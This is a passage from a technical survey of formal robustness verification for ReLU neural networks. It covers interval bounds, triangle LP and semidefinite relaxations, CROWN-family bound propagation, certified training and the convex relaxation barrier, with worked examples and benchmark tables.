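When GeoCert sorts faces by distance alone, it crosses −1 and −2 and stops at −2.5, and its lower bound rises from 1 to 2 to 2.5. With the margin, it visits the same faces, but the bound is already 2.33 at the first one. In larger networks, the margin also lets GeoCert skip regions where the network is far from changing its answer. With distance alone, it has to examine every region that meets the ball of radius ρ, and there can be exponentially many.

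Jordan and colleagues tested GeoCert on networks that distinguish the digits 1 and 7. On networks with 40 and 70 hidden units, GeoCert agreed with an exact solver based on mixed-integer programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers. The solver was faster in every case. For ℓ∞ distance, the solver took 0.7 and 0.9 seconds on average, while GeoCert took 4.0 and 1.3.

On a network with 60 hidden units, neither GeoCert nor the solver finished within five minutes, but GeoCert had the higher lower bound on every image. On one image its bound was 2.499, compared with 2.0 from the solver and 1.975 from a fast bound by Weng and colleagues. Part of GeoCert's lead over the solver comes from the set-up, because the solver tested only the radii 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on, and could not have certified anything between 2 and 4.

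## Enlarging the feasible set to prove robustness (2017–2018)

GeoCert proves lower bounds on ρ by visiting linear regions one at a time, but a large network has too many to visit. A convex relaxation covers every region within a given radius at once, because its constraints hold whether a ReLU is on or off. In 2017 and 2018, researchers proposed several relaxations that could prove robustness for much larger networks than exact solvers could then handle. They differ in how tightly they enclose the real network and how long they take to compute.

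### From a relaxed minimum to a proof

A verifier can minimise the margin between the right label and one wrong label under the relaxed constraints, instead of checking whether the relaxed set is empty. The relaxed minimum is never above the true minimum, so if it is positive, that wrong label cannot outscore the right one anywhere within the radius ε. A classifier with ten labels needs nine such proofs per input. If the relaxed minimum is zero or negative, there is no proof, and the solution that attains it may be spurious, meaning that its neuron values match no run of the network.

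Most of the relaxations below start from a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the input z of each ReLU. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is always on and its output a equals z. If u ≤ 0, it is always off and a = 0. Neither case needs relaxation, so the error comes only from unstable neurons, where l < 0 < u.

For the example network, the allowed inputs run from −ε to ε, which gives these bounds:

| Input of the ReLU | l | u | Unstable when |
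|---|---|---|---|
| x + 10 | 10 − ε | 10 + ε | ε > 10 |
| −x − 1 | −1 − ε | −1 + ε | ε > 1 |
| −x − 2 | −2 − ε | −2 + ε | ε > 2 |

For any radius below 10, the first ReLU simply outputs x + 10. Writing a₂ and a₃ for the outputs of the other two, the margin is

m = 3 − x − 4a₂ + a₃.

A lower bound on m therefore needs an upper bound on a₂ and a lower bound on a₃.

### Intervals

The cheapest relaxation keeps nothing but an interval for each neuron. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, store the midpoints μ of a layer's intervals and their half-widths r. For a layer with weights W and constants b, the next intervals have

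μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU then turns the interval from l to u into the interval from max(l, 0) to max(u, 0). The whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice.

In the example, with ε between 1 and 10, the intervals give x + 10 ≤ 10 + ε, a₂ ≤ ε − 1 and a₃ ≥ 0. The margin is then at least

13 − (10 + ε) − 4(ε − 1) + 0 = 7 − 5ε,

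which is positive for every ε below 1.40. Intervals therefore certify a radius of 1.40, little more than half of the true 2.5.

The bound is loose because it combines worst cases that cannot occur together. The first ReLU reaches 10 + ε only at x = ε, and the second reaches ε − 1 only at x = −ε. An interval for a neuron's values does not record which input produced which value, and in a deep network this information is lost again at every layer. Gowal and colleagues avoid one such loss by merging the last layer with the subtraction of the two scores and bounding the margin directly, as the calculation above does.

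### The triangle

A tighter relaxation keeps the connection between a ReLU's input and its output. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, replaced each unstable ReLU with three linear inequalities:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, and a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The third inequality describes the line from (l, 0) to (u, u), the two ends of the ReLU's graph. Together the three inequalities enclose a triangle, the smallest convex set containing that graph between l and u.

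All constraints are now linear, so finding the lowest margin is an LP. In the example, the upper line for the second ReLU is

a₂ ≤ (ε − 1)(ε − x)/(2ε).

The LP makes a₂ as large as this allows and a₃ as small as possible, namely max(0, −x − 2). Substituting both into the margin gives

m ≥ 5 − 2ε + (1 − 2/ε)x + max(0, −x − 2).

For ε up to 2, the second ReLU is the only unstable one, and the lowest value is still positive. For ε above 2, the right-hand side falls as x decreases towards −2 and rises again beyond it. Its minimum is at x = −2:

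m ≥ 3 − 2ε + 4/ε.

This reaches zero when 2ε² − 3ε − 4 = 0, whose positive root is (3 + √41)/4, or about 2.35. The triangle LP thus certifies 2.35. The LP for the starting region gave an upper bound of 3.0, so ρ lies between 2.35 and 3.0.

At ε = 2.4 the network is still robust, but the triangle LP gives a margin of −0.13, with x = −2 and a₂ = 1.28. Running the network at x = −2 shows that this solution is spurious, since the real ReLU outputs exactly 1 and the real margin is 1.

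Ehlers also shrank the triangles. The method adds the negation of the property, here m ≤ 0, to the constraints and solves two more LPs for each neuron to tighten l and u. The new bounds cover every possible counterexample, but not every allowed input. At ε = 2.4, adding m ≤ 0 leaves only inputs between −2.16 and −1.2. The second ReLU is always on in that range, so its triangle disappears. The lowest margin is then 0.68, which contradicts m ≤ 0 and proves robustness at ε = 2.4.

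Ehlers used the triangle as one step of an exact solver, where it rules out many combinations of ReLU states at once. For verifiers that rely on the relaxation alone, the computation needed to solve the LPs is an obstacle. Each LP has a variable for every neuron, and finding good values of l and u takes two LPs per neuron. Salman, Yang and colleagues point out in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) that this can mean solving millions of LPs for a practical network.

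### One line above and one below

The LP solver becomes unnecessary if each unstable ReLU has only one lower line instead of two. Any line a ≥ αz with α between 0 and 1 is valid, because it never rises above the ReLU. The upper line stays the same. A verifier can then compute a bound by working backwards from the output:

1. Write the margin as a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs.
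2. Replace each unstable ReLU by its lower line if its coefficient is positive and by its upper line if the coefficient is negative.
3. Substitute the weighted sums of the layer before and repeat until only the network's input remains.
4. Minimise the resulting function c + v·x over the ball. Its lowest value is c + v·x₀ − ε‖v‖₁, where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute coefficients.

Unlike interval arithmetic, this method keeps the dependence on x until the last step, so terms from different neurons can cancel. In the example, the upper line for a₂ contributes a term in x that partly offsets the −x from the first ReLU.

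Verifiers of this family differ mainly in the lower slope α. Fast-Lin, by Weng and colleagues, sets α = u/(u − l), which makes the lower line parallel to the upper one. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN as a generalisation of Fast-Lin. CROWN minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU by setting α = 1 if u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise. Salman and colleagues group DeepPoly, a verifier by Singh and colleagues, with CROWN because it also lets the two lines have different slopes.

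With the slope fixed at 0 for the last unit, the example has a₃ ≥ 0. For ε above 2, the bound on the margin is then lowest at x = −ε:

m ≥ 5 − 2ε − (ε − 2) = 7 − 3ε.

This certifies 7/3, or about 2.33. CROWN's rule picks the same slope, because u is much smaller than |l| for this unit. Fast-Lin's parallel line gives m ≥ 5 − 2.5ε + 2/ε and certifies slightly more, about 2.34. So the smallest area around a single ReLU does not always give the best bound on the margin. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about area-minimising lines in general.

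On real networks CROWN's rule did better. Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods on 100 random test images per dataset. These are the average certified radii in the ℓ∞ norm:

| Network | Fast-Lin | CROWN | Gain | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.00823 | 0.00997 | 21% | 1.5 s and 3.6 s |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.00134 | 0.00169 | 26% | 9.0 s and 16.7 s |

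For each image, they tested only one wrong label, chosen at random. A radius that covers all nine wrong labels can't be larger, so these averages overstate the robustness the methods would certify against an attack that could aim for any wrong label. The comparison between the methods is fair, since both were tested on the same images and labels.

For a network of L layers with n neurons each, CROWN takes time of order L²n³. The factor L² arises because CROWN requires l and u for every hidden layer and computes them with a separate backward pass from each one. Weng and colleagues compared Fast-Lin, which does not use an LP solver, with LP-based methods. On larger networks, Fast-Lin's bounds were within 35% of the LP-based bounds, and usually within about 10%, while the computation was 33 to 14,000 times faster.

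CROWN also works for activation functions that are not piecewise linear, such as tanh and the sigmoid, using tangents and chords of the curve as its two lines. Backward substitution was still the basis of leading verifiers in 2026. According to Kern and colleagues, under mild conditions it gives the same bound as an LP solver would for the two-line relaxation.

### The dual problem

*Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) derives almost the same algorithm from the triangle LP. It uses the LP's dual, as does the region search by Croce and colleagues. The dual is a maximisation over different variables, and its value never exceeds the original minimum.

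Any feasible point of the dual gives a valid lower bound on the margin, so a verifier can stop before solving the dual to optimality. Further optimization can only improve the bound. If a solver stops early on the original LP, the margin it has reached may be above the minimum, so it does not prove robustness.

Wong and Kolter showed that the dual of the triangle relaxation has the form of a network that runs backwards, nearly identical to backpropagation. The only free choice is a number α between 0 and 1 for each unstable neuron, which plays the same role as the slope of the lower line described above.

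In the example at ε = 2.3, the only choice that matters is the α of the third ReLU. The dual bound is

m ≥ 0.4 − 2α − |0.3 − 2.3α|.

| α | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 |
| 0.065, the value of u/(u − l) | 0.120 |
| 0.130 | 0.139 |
| 1 | −3.600 |

All four bounds are correct, since the real margin never falls below 0.4 within this radius. The first three prove robustness, but the last is too loose to do so. The best choice, α = 0.130, attains the minimum of the triangle LP, and later verifiers search for such values. Wong and Kolter instead fixed α = u/(u − l) throughout because the backward pass then becomes a linear function. Fast-Lin uses the same α.

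They computed l and u layer by layer with the same dual bound. This requires a pass through the network for every input coordinate and another for every unstable neuron. They said this step scales worst of any in their method, and considered it completely infeasible for images the size of those in ImageNet, a large dataset of photographs.

### Semidefinite relaxation

The relaxations so far treat each ReLU separately. Given the input, the triangle for one neuron places no condition on the output of its neighbour. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, proposed a relaxation that links them. They began with an exact description of the ReLU that contains no OR:

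a(a − z) = 0, a ≥ z, and a ≥ 0.

The equation forces a to be either 0 or z, and the inequalities rule out the smaller of the two. Only the equation is non-convex, because it multiplies variables.

The next step is to treat each product of two variables as a new variable. Let the vector v contain the number 1, the network's inputs and all the ReLU outputs. The products of its entries form the matrix P = vvᵀ, and every constraint above is linear in the entries of P. The requirement that P = vvᵀ is not convex, so the relaxation replaces it with the weaker requirement that P be positive semidefinite, which means that wᵀPw ≥ 0 for every vector w. Every matrix vvᵀ has this property, and the matrices that have it form a convex set. The result is a semidefinite program (SDP), a convex problem that is harder to solve than an LP.

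A small network from the same paper illustrates the gain. It has two inputs x₁ and x₂, each between −ε and ε, and two ReLUs that compute a₁ = max(x₁ + x₂, 0) and a₂ = max(x₁ − x₂, 0). The task is to find an upper bound on a₁ + a₂, whose true maximum is 2ε. The triangle's upper lines are a₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2ε)/2 and a₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 2ε)/2, which together allow a₁ + a₂ to reach 3ε. The SDP gives (1 + √2)ε, or about 2.41ε, because the matrix P constrains x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ jointly.

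Raghunathan and colleagues proved that this advantage can grow with the size of the network. For a network with d inputs, one hidden layer of k neurons and random ±1 weights, the LP's upper bound on the sum of the outputs is at least kd/2. With high probability, the SDP's bound is at most a constant times (k√d + d√k).

For a single ReLU, on the other hand, the triangle is tighter than the SDP. The running example shows the effect, because its one-dimensional input leaves little to gain from linking neurons. If the first ReLU is treated as linear, the SDP allows a₂ to be as large as

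(√(1 + 2x + ε²) − x − 1)/2.

The lowest margin is then 2.5 − ε²/2, which certifies √5, or about 2.24. For ε between 2 and 2.5, the five relaxations compare as follows with the exact answer:

| Method | Lower bound on the margin | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 7 − 5ε | 1.40 |
| Semidefinite | 2.5 − ε²/2 | 2.24 |
| Two lines, lower slope 0 | 7 − 3ε | 2.33 |
| Two parallel lines | 5 − 2.5ε + 2/ε | 2.34 |
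| Triangle LP | 3 − 2ε + 4/ε | 2.35 |
| Exact | 5 − 2ε | 2.50 |

The SDP also takes a lot of computation to solve. Its matrix has a row and a column for every input coordinate and every ReLU, so for a digit classifier with 784 inputs and 350 hidden neurons, it has more than a million entries. On a four-core processor, Raghunathan and colleagues needed about 25 minutes per image for the SDP and 5 minutes for the LP. They expected standard solvers to fail on convolutional networks.

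A few months earlier, the same three researchers had used an SDP differently. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) bounds how steeply the margin can fall. Within radius ε, the margin can drop by at most ε times the largest ℓ₁ norm of its gradient. For a network with one hidden layer, they let the slope of each ReLU take any value from 0 to 1, regardless of the input. The resulting maximisation resembles MAX-CUT, an NP-hard graph-partitioning problem for which a good semidefinite relaxation had been known since 1995. The bound depends only on the weights, so one SDP for each pair of labels serves every test image. Its drawback is that it uses the steepest slope anywhere, even if the network is much flatter near real images.

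### Training a network to have tight bounds

These relaxations often failed to prove robustness at useful radii for ordinary networks. On a conventionally trained MNIST network, Wong and Kolter could certify correctly classified digits only to a radius of about 0.007, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They therefore changed the network through certified training, in which gradient descent reduces a loss computed from the relaxed worst-case margins instead of the ordinary ones.

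Adversarial training instead computes its loss from the points that an attack finds, so it can lower the loss merely by making that attack fail, as the tuning of LeNet on L-BFGS showed. A relaxation errs in the opposite direction, as Raghunathan and colleagues argue in their paper on certified defenses. Where the relaxation is loose, the loss is too high, so the optimiser moves towards weights that make it tight.

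Their own network for MNIST had an ordinary test error of 4.2%, and they proved that no change of up to 0.1 per pixel could raise the error above 35%. Wong and Kolter, working at the same time, lowered this bound to 5.82% with a convolutional network, a type the other method could not handle. They also tested their method on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), human activities recorded by sensors (HAR) and photographs of house numbers (SVHN). In the table, the certified error is the share of test inputs for which the relaxation fails to prove that the network gives the right answer everywhere within ε, so no attack within ε can cause a higher error.

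| Data and ε | Training | Ordinary error | Error under PGD | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | ordinary | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | certified | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | ordinary | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | certified | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| HAR, 0.05 | ordinary | 4.95% | 63.82% | 81.56% |
| HAR, 0.05 | certified | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |
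| SVHN, 0.01 | ordinary | 16.01% | 83.43% | 100% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | certified | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

The true worst-case error lies between the last two columns. For the certified networks these columns differ little, by between 0.4 percentage points (HAR) and 6.9 (SVHN), so the relaxation had become tight. (The paper's text gives 42.09% for the SVHN bound, which disagrees with its table.) Ordinary accuracy fell only slightly on MNIST, but on Fashion-MNIST the ordinary error more than doubled.

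The same bound can screen inputs whose correct label is unknown. If it proves that the network gives the same label to every input within ε of the one received, then the received input cannot be a correctly classified input that was altered by at most ε to change its label. The test flags every such altered input, but it also flags some harmless ones.

Training the MNIST network took about five hours on one graphics card, 100 to 1,000 times as long as ordinary training. Wong, Metzen and colleagues reduced this time in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) by using random projections to estimate the bounds during training, so that computation grew linearly rather than quadratically with the number of hidden units. They also chained several networks into cascades. Their certified error was 3.1% on MNIST at ε = 0.1 and 36.4% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 (two levels on the 0–255 scale).

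A network trained for one relaxation does not necessarily suit another. Raghunathan and colleagues applied their SDP, the triangle LP and their earlier slope bound to three MNIST networks at ε = 0.1. For each, they counted how many of 1,000 test digits remained without a proof:

| The network was trained with | Error under PGD | No proof by SDP | No proof by LP | No proof by slope bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
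| Slope bound | 15% | 20% | 97% | 35% |
| LP bound | 18% | 20% | 22% | 93% |
| PGD attacks | 9% | 18% | 100% | not applicable |

The LP and the slope bound worked only on networks trained for them, whereas the SDP worked on all three. Unstable neurons explain much of the LP's behaviour. For a typical digit, 20% of the hidden units could switch state in the network trained with the LP bound, compared with 75% in the one trained with the slope bound. The LP failed 100% of the time in the last row partly because that network has several hidden layers, and the LP and SDP both took l and u from interval bounds, which are loose in deeper layers. The LP would have done better with tighter bounds.

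Gowal and colleagues found that even interval bounds, which are loose at the start of training, could suffice for certified training because the network adapts to them. They started with the ordinary loss and gradually shifted half of its weight to the interval bound. They also increased the perturbation radius gradually from zero to its target, without which the method did not work well. On a small MNIST network, an epoch of their method took 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 for ordinary training, 8.5 for adversarial training and two minutes for the method of Wong and colleagues with random projections.

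| Data and ε | Ordinary error, ordinary training | Ordinary error, interval training | Error under PGD, interval training | Certified error, interval training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.65% | 1.66% | 6.12% | 8.05% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 16.66% | 29.84% | 45.09% | 49.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 16.66% | 50.51% | 65.23% | 67.96% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 48.84% | 84.04% | 90.88% | 93.87% |

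The certified errors for MNIST and CIFAR-10 come from an exact solver limited to ten minutes per image, with an LP as a fallback. After training, intervals alone gave certified errors close to these, 8.21% on MNIST and 68.44% on CIFAR-10 at the larger radius. At the smaller radius on CIFAR-10, the interval bound was clearly looser, at 55.88%. The tighter relaxation also trained a better network at that radius, a single network by Wong and colleagues with a certified error of 46.11% and an ordinary error of 31.72%.

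On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, training for the guarantee tripled the ordinary error, and the guarantee covered only about a third of the test images. The ImageNet network was the first with a meaningful guarantee on that dataset, where guessing would give an error of 99.9%. However, it misclassified 84% of unaltered images and was guaranteed to be right on only 6%. An adversarially trained network of the same design had much lower errors, 51.52% on unaltered images and 70.03% under PGD, but Gowal and colleagues could not prove any useful bound for it.

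## How tight a relaxation can be, and at what cost (2019–2026)

Certified training adapts a network to a loose relaxation. Proofs about networks trained in other ways usually need a tighter one. In 2019, Salman and colleagues showed that relaxations that handle one ReLU at a time can only get so tight, a limit they called the convex relaxation barrier. Researchers have since found a way to reach this limit with little computation, and several ways to get past it that require more.

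### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues treat the existing methods as one family. Each method bounds every activation function below by a convex function and above by a concave function, and allows any output between the two. The family includes the triangle LP, Fast-Lin, CROWN, DeepPoly and the dual bound of Wong and Kolter.

The best member bounds the activation from below with the highest possible convex function and from above with the lowest possible concave one. For a ReLU, these two functions enclose the triangle. Every other member allows all the points in the triangle, and usually more, so its lower bound on the margin can't be higher.

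In 2018, Dvijotham and colleagues proposed taking the dual of the original, non-convex problem without first relaxing the ReLUs, but the resulting bound can be no tighter than that of the triangle relaxation. The dual turns the equations that link the layers into penalties in the objective. Each ReLU's input z and output a then appear in a separate linear function, which the dual minimises over the ReLU's graph between l and u. A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over the smallest convex set containing it, which here is the triangle. Salman and colleagues prove that the dual and the convex relaxation give equal bounds for ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and several other activation functions.

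In the running example, the barrier is the triangle's certified radius of 2.35, while ρ is 2.5. Ehlers had already exceeded this barrier in 2017, proving robustness at 2.4 by computing l and u only for possible counterexamples. That method is outside the family, whose l and u must hold for every allowed input. Semidefinite relaxations are also outside it because they link neurons to each other.

To learn how much the barrier matters in practice, Salman and colleagues computed the triangle bound with the best l and u that the family allows. They solved the LPs on a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes, and the experiments used more than 22 CPU-years.

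In tests on ten images from each dataset, the smallest radius at which PGD found a counterexample was typically 1.5 to 5 times the largest radius the LPs could certify on MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training. The ratio was below 1.5 on MNIST networks trained with Wong and Kolter's bound, and between 1.5 and 2 on all CIFAR-10 networks. The LPs did only slightly better than Wong and Kolter's much faster bound.

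### How much of the gap comes from the relaxation

Those ratios don't measure the looseness of the relaxation alone, because PGD can overstate ρ. Each ratio is a product of two errors:

PGD distance / certified radius = (PGD distance / ρ) × (ρ / certified radius).

In the running example, PGD started at x = 0 finds the counterexample at 3, and the triangle LP certifies 2.35. Their ratio, 1.28, is the product of a factor of 1.20 from the attack and 1.06 from the relaxation. Nobody computed ρ for the ten images, so the two factors are unknown for them.

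Another experiment by Salman and colleagues does separate them, at least partly. They bounded the worst-case error of MNIST networks from below with PGD and from above with relaxations. They also ran an exact solver with a limit of one hour, which gives a range when it runs out of time. These are the results for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons:

| Training | ε | PGD | Exact solver | Triangle LP | Wong and Kolter's bound |
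|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| PGD attacks | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.2 | 33.85% | 36.33% | 37.50% | 41.67% |
| Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

On the ordinary network, the triangle LP overstates the error by at least 12.9 percentage points, while PGD understates it by at most 3.4. Most of the gap between the two figures therefore comes from the relaxation. On the adversarially trained network, the LP overstates the error by at least 27 points.

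The exact error is known for the networks in the last three rows. At radius 0.1, the LP bound is 2.8 points too high and the PGD bound is 1.1 points too low. At 0.3, the LP bound is 0.3 points too high and the PGD bound is 2.6 points too low, so almost all of the gap between them comes from the attack. The barrier is a serious obstacle for networks not trained to be verifiable, but the gap between an attack's bound and a proven bound is a poor measure of it.

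In some cases, the LP was also noticeably tighter than the faster bound. On the ordinary network, it closed about a third of the gap between that bound and PGD, but it required much more computation.

### Reaching the triangle bound without an LP solver

CROWN picks the slope α of each lower line a ≥ αz by a fixed rule. Xu and colleagues proposed in 2021 to search for better slopes instead. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) calls this method α-CROWN and describes it as gradient ascent on the slopes. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) spells out the steps:

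1. Compute interval bounds for every layer and give each unstable ReLU a slope between 0 and 1.
2. Go through the layers in order and recompute l and u by backward substitution with the current slopes.
3. Move all the slopes a small step in the direction that raises the final lower bound. If a slope leaves the range from 0 to 1, put it back at the nearer end.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a chosen number of rounds.

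Every round gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time, but each round requires a full set of backward passes.

In the running example at ε = 2.35, a slope of α for the third ReLU gives the bound

m ≥ 0.3 − 2α − |0.35 − 2.35α|.

CROWN sets α = 0, which gives a bound of −0.05, too low for a proof. The bound rises with α until α = 0.149, where it is about 0.002, which is just enough. This better slope raises the certified radius from 2.33 to 2.35, the same radius that the triangle LP certifies.

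The match follows from duality. The two lower sides of the triangle, a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z, are equivalent to all the inequalities a ≥ αz with α between 0 and 1. The LP applies all of these at once, whereas backward substitution applies only one, but its slope α can be chosen. For fixed l and u, these slopes are the free variables in Wong and Kolter's dual, and Salman and colleagues proved that the best dual value equals the LP's minimum.

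α-CROWN can even beat a typical LP verifier, according to the description of the α,β-CROWN verifier in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021). Such a verifier computes l and u once by a cheap method and then solves an LP for the last layer. α-CROWN keeps improving l and u along with the final bound. It can't beat the LPs in the 22-CPU-year experiment, though, since those used the best l and u available within the family. Five years later, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still lists optimised slopes among the components of α,β-CROWN, which runs them on graphics processors.

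### Relaxing neurons together

Raghunathan and colleagues used a two-input network to show how relaxing each ReLU separately loosens the bound. The network computes a₁ = max(x₁ + x₂, 0) and a₂ = max(x₁ − x₂, 0), with each input between −ε and ε. The true maximum of a₁ + a₂ is 2ε, but the triangle relaxations of the two ReLUs allow it to reach 3ε.

One remedy is to relax both ReLUs jointly. Their inputs, z₁ and z₂, always satisfy |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2ε. Each output is at most the absolute value of its input, so a₁ + a₂ ≤ 2ε for every allowed input. Adding this linear inequality to the LP gives the exact maximum. Singh and colleagues introduced this approach in 2019 as k-ReLU, which derives inequalities for groups of up to k unstable neurons. In 2022, Müller and colleagues introduced PRIMA, which uses faster approximate computations to handle many overlapping groups.

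Tjandraatmadja and colleagues (2020) found another remedy, which still relaxes one ReLU at a time. The triangle relates the output a₁ only to the sum x₁ + x₂. Their multivariate relaxation relates it to x₁ and x₂ individually:

a₁ ≤ x₁ + ε and a₁ ≤ x₂ + ε.

The triangle's upper line is the average of these two. For the other ReLU, one of the new inequalities is a₂ ≤ ε − x₂. Adding it to a₁ ≤ x₂ + ε gives a₁ + a₂ ≤ 2ε, which is again the exact answer.

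One remedy can help where the other does not. In the running example, every ReLU has the same single input, so the multivariate relaxation is no tighter than the triangle. But a joint relaxation of the second and third ReLUs certifies every radius below the true radius of 2.5.

Both relaxations become harder to compute as they cover more inputs or neurons. The multivariate relaxation can need exponentially many inequalities for a neuron with many inputs, although Tjandraatmadja and colleagues showed how to find a violated one quickly, so a solver can add them as needed. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) consider joint relaxations with inequalities that add, subtract or omit each neuron's term. A group of d neurons has 3ᵈ − 2d − 1 such combinations that include at least two neurons: 4 when d = 2, 20 when d = 3 and 72 when d = 4.

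The method therefore relaxes only two or three neurons jointly and uses single-neuron bounds for the rest of the network. It chooses those neurons using a score adapted from branch and bound. To tighten an inequality for two ReLUs, it bounds the inequality in each of the four on/off combinations and keeps the weakest result, which is valid in all four.

Shmuel and Katz added this step to the start of Marabou, an exact solver, and ran it on 344 robustness queries for small MNIST networks, with a time limit of just under four hours per query. Marabou alone solved 202 queries. With a few jointly relaxed neurons it solved 301, but with joint relaxations for nearly all neurons it solved only 94, because computing the relaxations used up the time.

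Most of the advantage came from one network with eight layers of 100 neurons, which accounts for 65 of the 99 additional queries. On another network, which contains products of neurons and a softmax, relaxing nearly all neurons jointly solved all 36 queries, compared with 29 for the partial method and 10 for Marabou alone. The partial method had a lower average time than Marabou alone (619 versus 751 seconds), but each average covers only the queries that method solved, so the difference is weak evidence that it is faster.

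### What a relaxation can express

A loose bound might be due to the particular network, since many networks compute the same function and some are easier to bound. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023), Baader and colleagues asked which functions can be computed by at least one network that a given relaxation bounds exactly.

Every convex piecewise linear function of one variable can be written as a network that the triangle or DeepPoly relaxation analyzes exactly, which isn't true of intervals. The triangle allows exponentially more such networks than DeepPoly. With joint relaxations, a single-layer network is enough for any piecewise linear function of one variable, convex or not.

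With two variables, the triangle relaxation already fails to give exact bounds for max(x₁, x₂). The obvious network computes this function as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the triangle allows the ReLU to output 0.5 when both inputs are 1, so the upper bound is 1.5 instead of 1. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, cite Baader and colleagues for the general result that no ReLU network computing this function has exact bounds under the triangle. This also limits certified training, because training cannot make the triangle bounds exact for a network that computes such a function.

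The multivariate relaxation bounds the obvious network exactly by adding the inequality a ≤ 1 − x₂, which caps x₂ + a at 1. k-ReLU does not help because the network has only one unstable neuron, so there is no other to group it with.

For a network with one hidden layer, a joint relaxation that covered enough neurons would be exact. The margin is a linear function of the input and the layer's outputs, so its minimum over the convex hull of the input-output pairs the layer can produce is the true minimum. But Sälzer and Lange showed that verification is NP-hard even for one hidden layer, so finding that minimum must be NP-hard too.

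With more layers, even unlimited computation isn't enough. Mao and colleagues prove that the best possible layer-by-layer relaxation, which treats all the neurons of a layer jointly, can still be wrong by any amount. Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1 and a layer with outputs

u₁ = max(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5, 0) and u₂ = max(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5, 0).

This layer can produce (2, 0) and (0, 2), but whenever both outputs are positive, they add up to at most 1. The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, whose true minimum is 1. The point (1, 1) lies halfway between (2, 0) and (0, 2), so any convex set that contains the layer's real outputs also contains this point, where the function is 0. The later layers can't exclude the point because their constraints don't restrict the first layer's outputs. Multiplying the final weights by 100 raises the error from at least 1 to at least 100.

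Mao and colleagues show that relaxing any fixed number of layers together doesn't fully solve the problem, and they extend the result to sigmoid and tanh networks. They also give two ways to restore exactness. One is to add a polynomial number of specially designed ReLUs that leave the network's function unchanged, but this method doesn't work for single-neuron relaxations. The other is to split the input set into convex pieces, and joint relaxations need fewer pieces than single-neuron ones.

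### Semidefinite bounds without a semidefinite solver

Semidefinite solvers were already slow for small networks in 2018. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still judged them too computationally demanding for networks with more than 10,000 neurons. Their method uses semidefinite theory only to derive better lines for backward substitution.

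They designed it mainly for ℓ₂ changes, for which bound propagation works badly. The allowed inputs then form a ball, but α-CROWN's lines must be valid over the whole box of neuron values given by every l and u in a layer. The corners of a box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or 28 times as far for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. Chiu and colleagues show that α-CROWN's lines, with the best slopes, add no looseness over the box itself, so the looseness comes from using a box in place of the ball.

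SDP-CROWN (Chiu et al., 2025) requires the lines to be valid only where the box overlaps an ellipsoid whose axes must be parallel to the coordinate axes. A layer's weights usually tilt and stretch the set of values they act on, and an axis-aligned ellipsoid around a thin, tilted set includes a lot of space outside that set. The method therefore worked well mainly on networks trained to limit this stretching.

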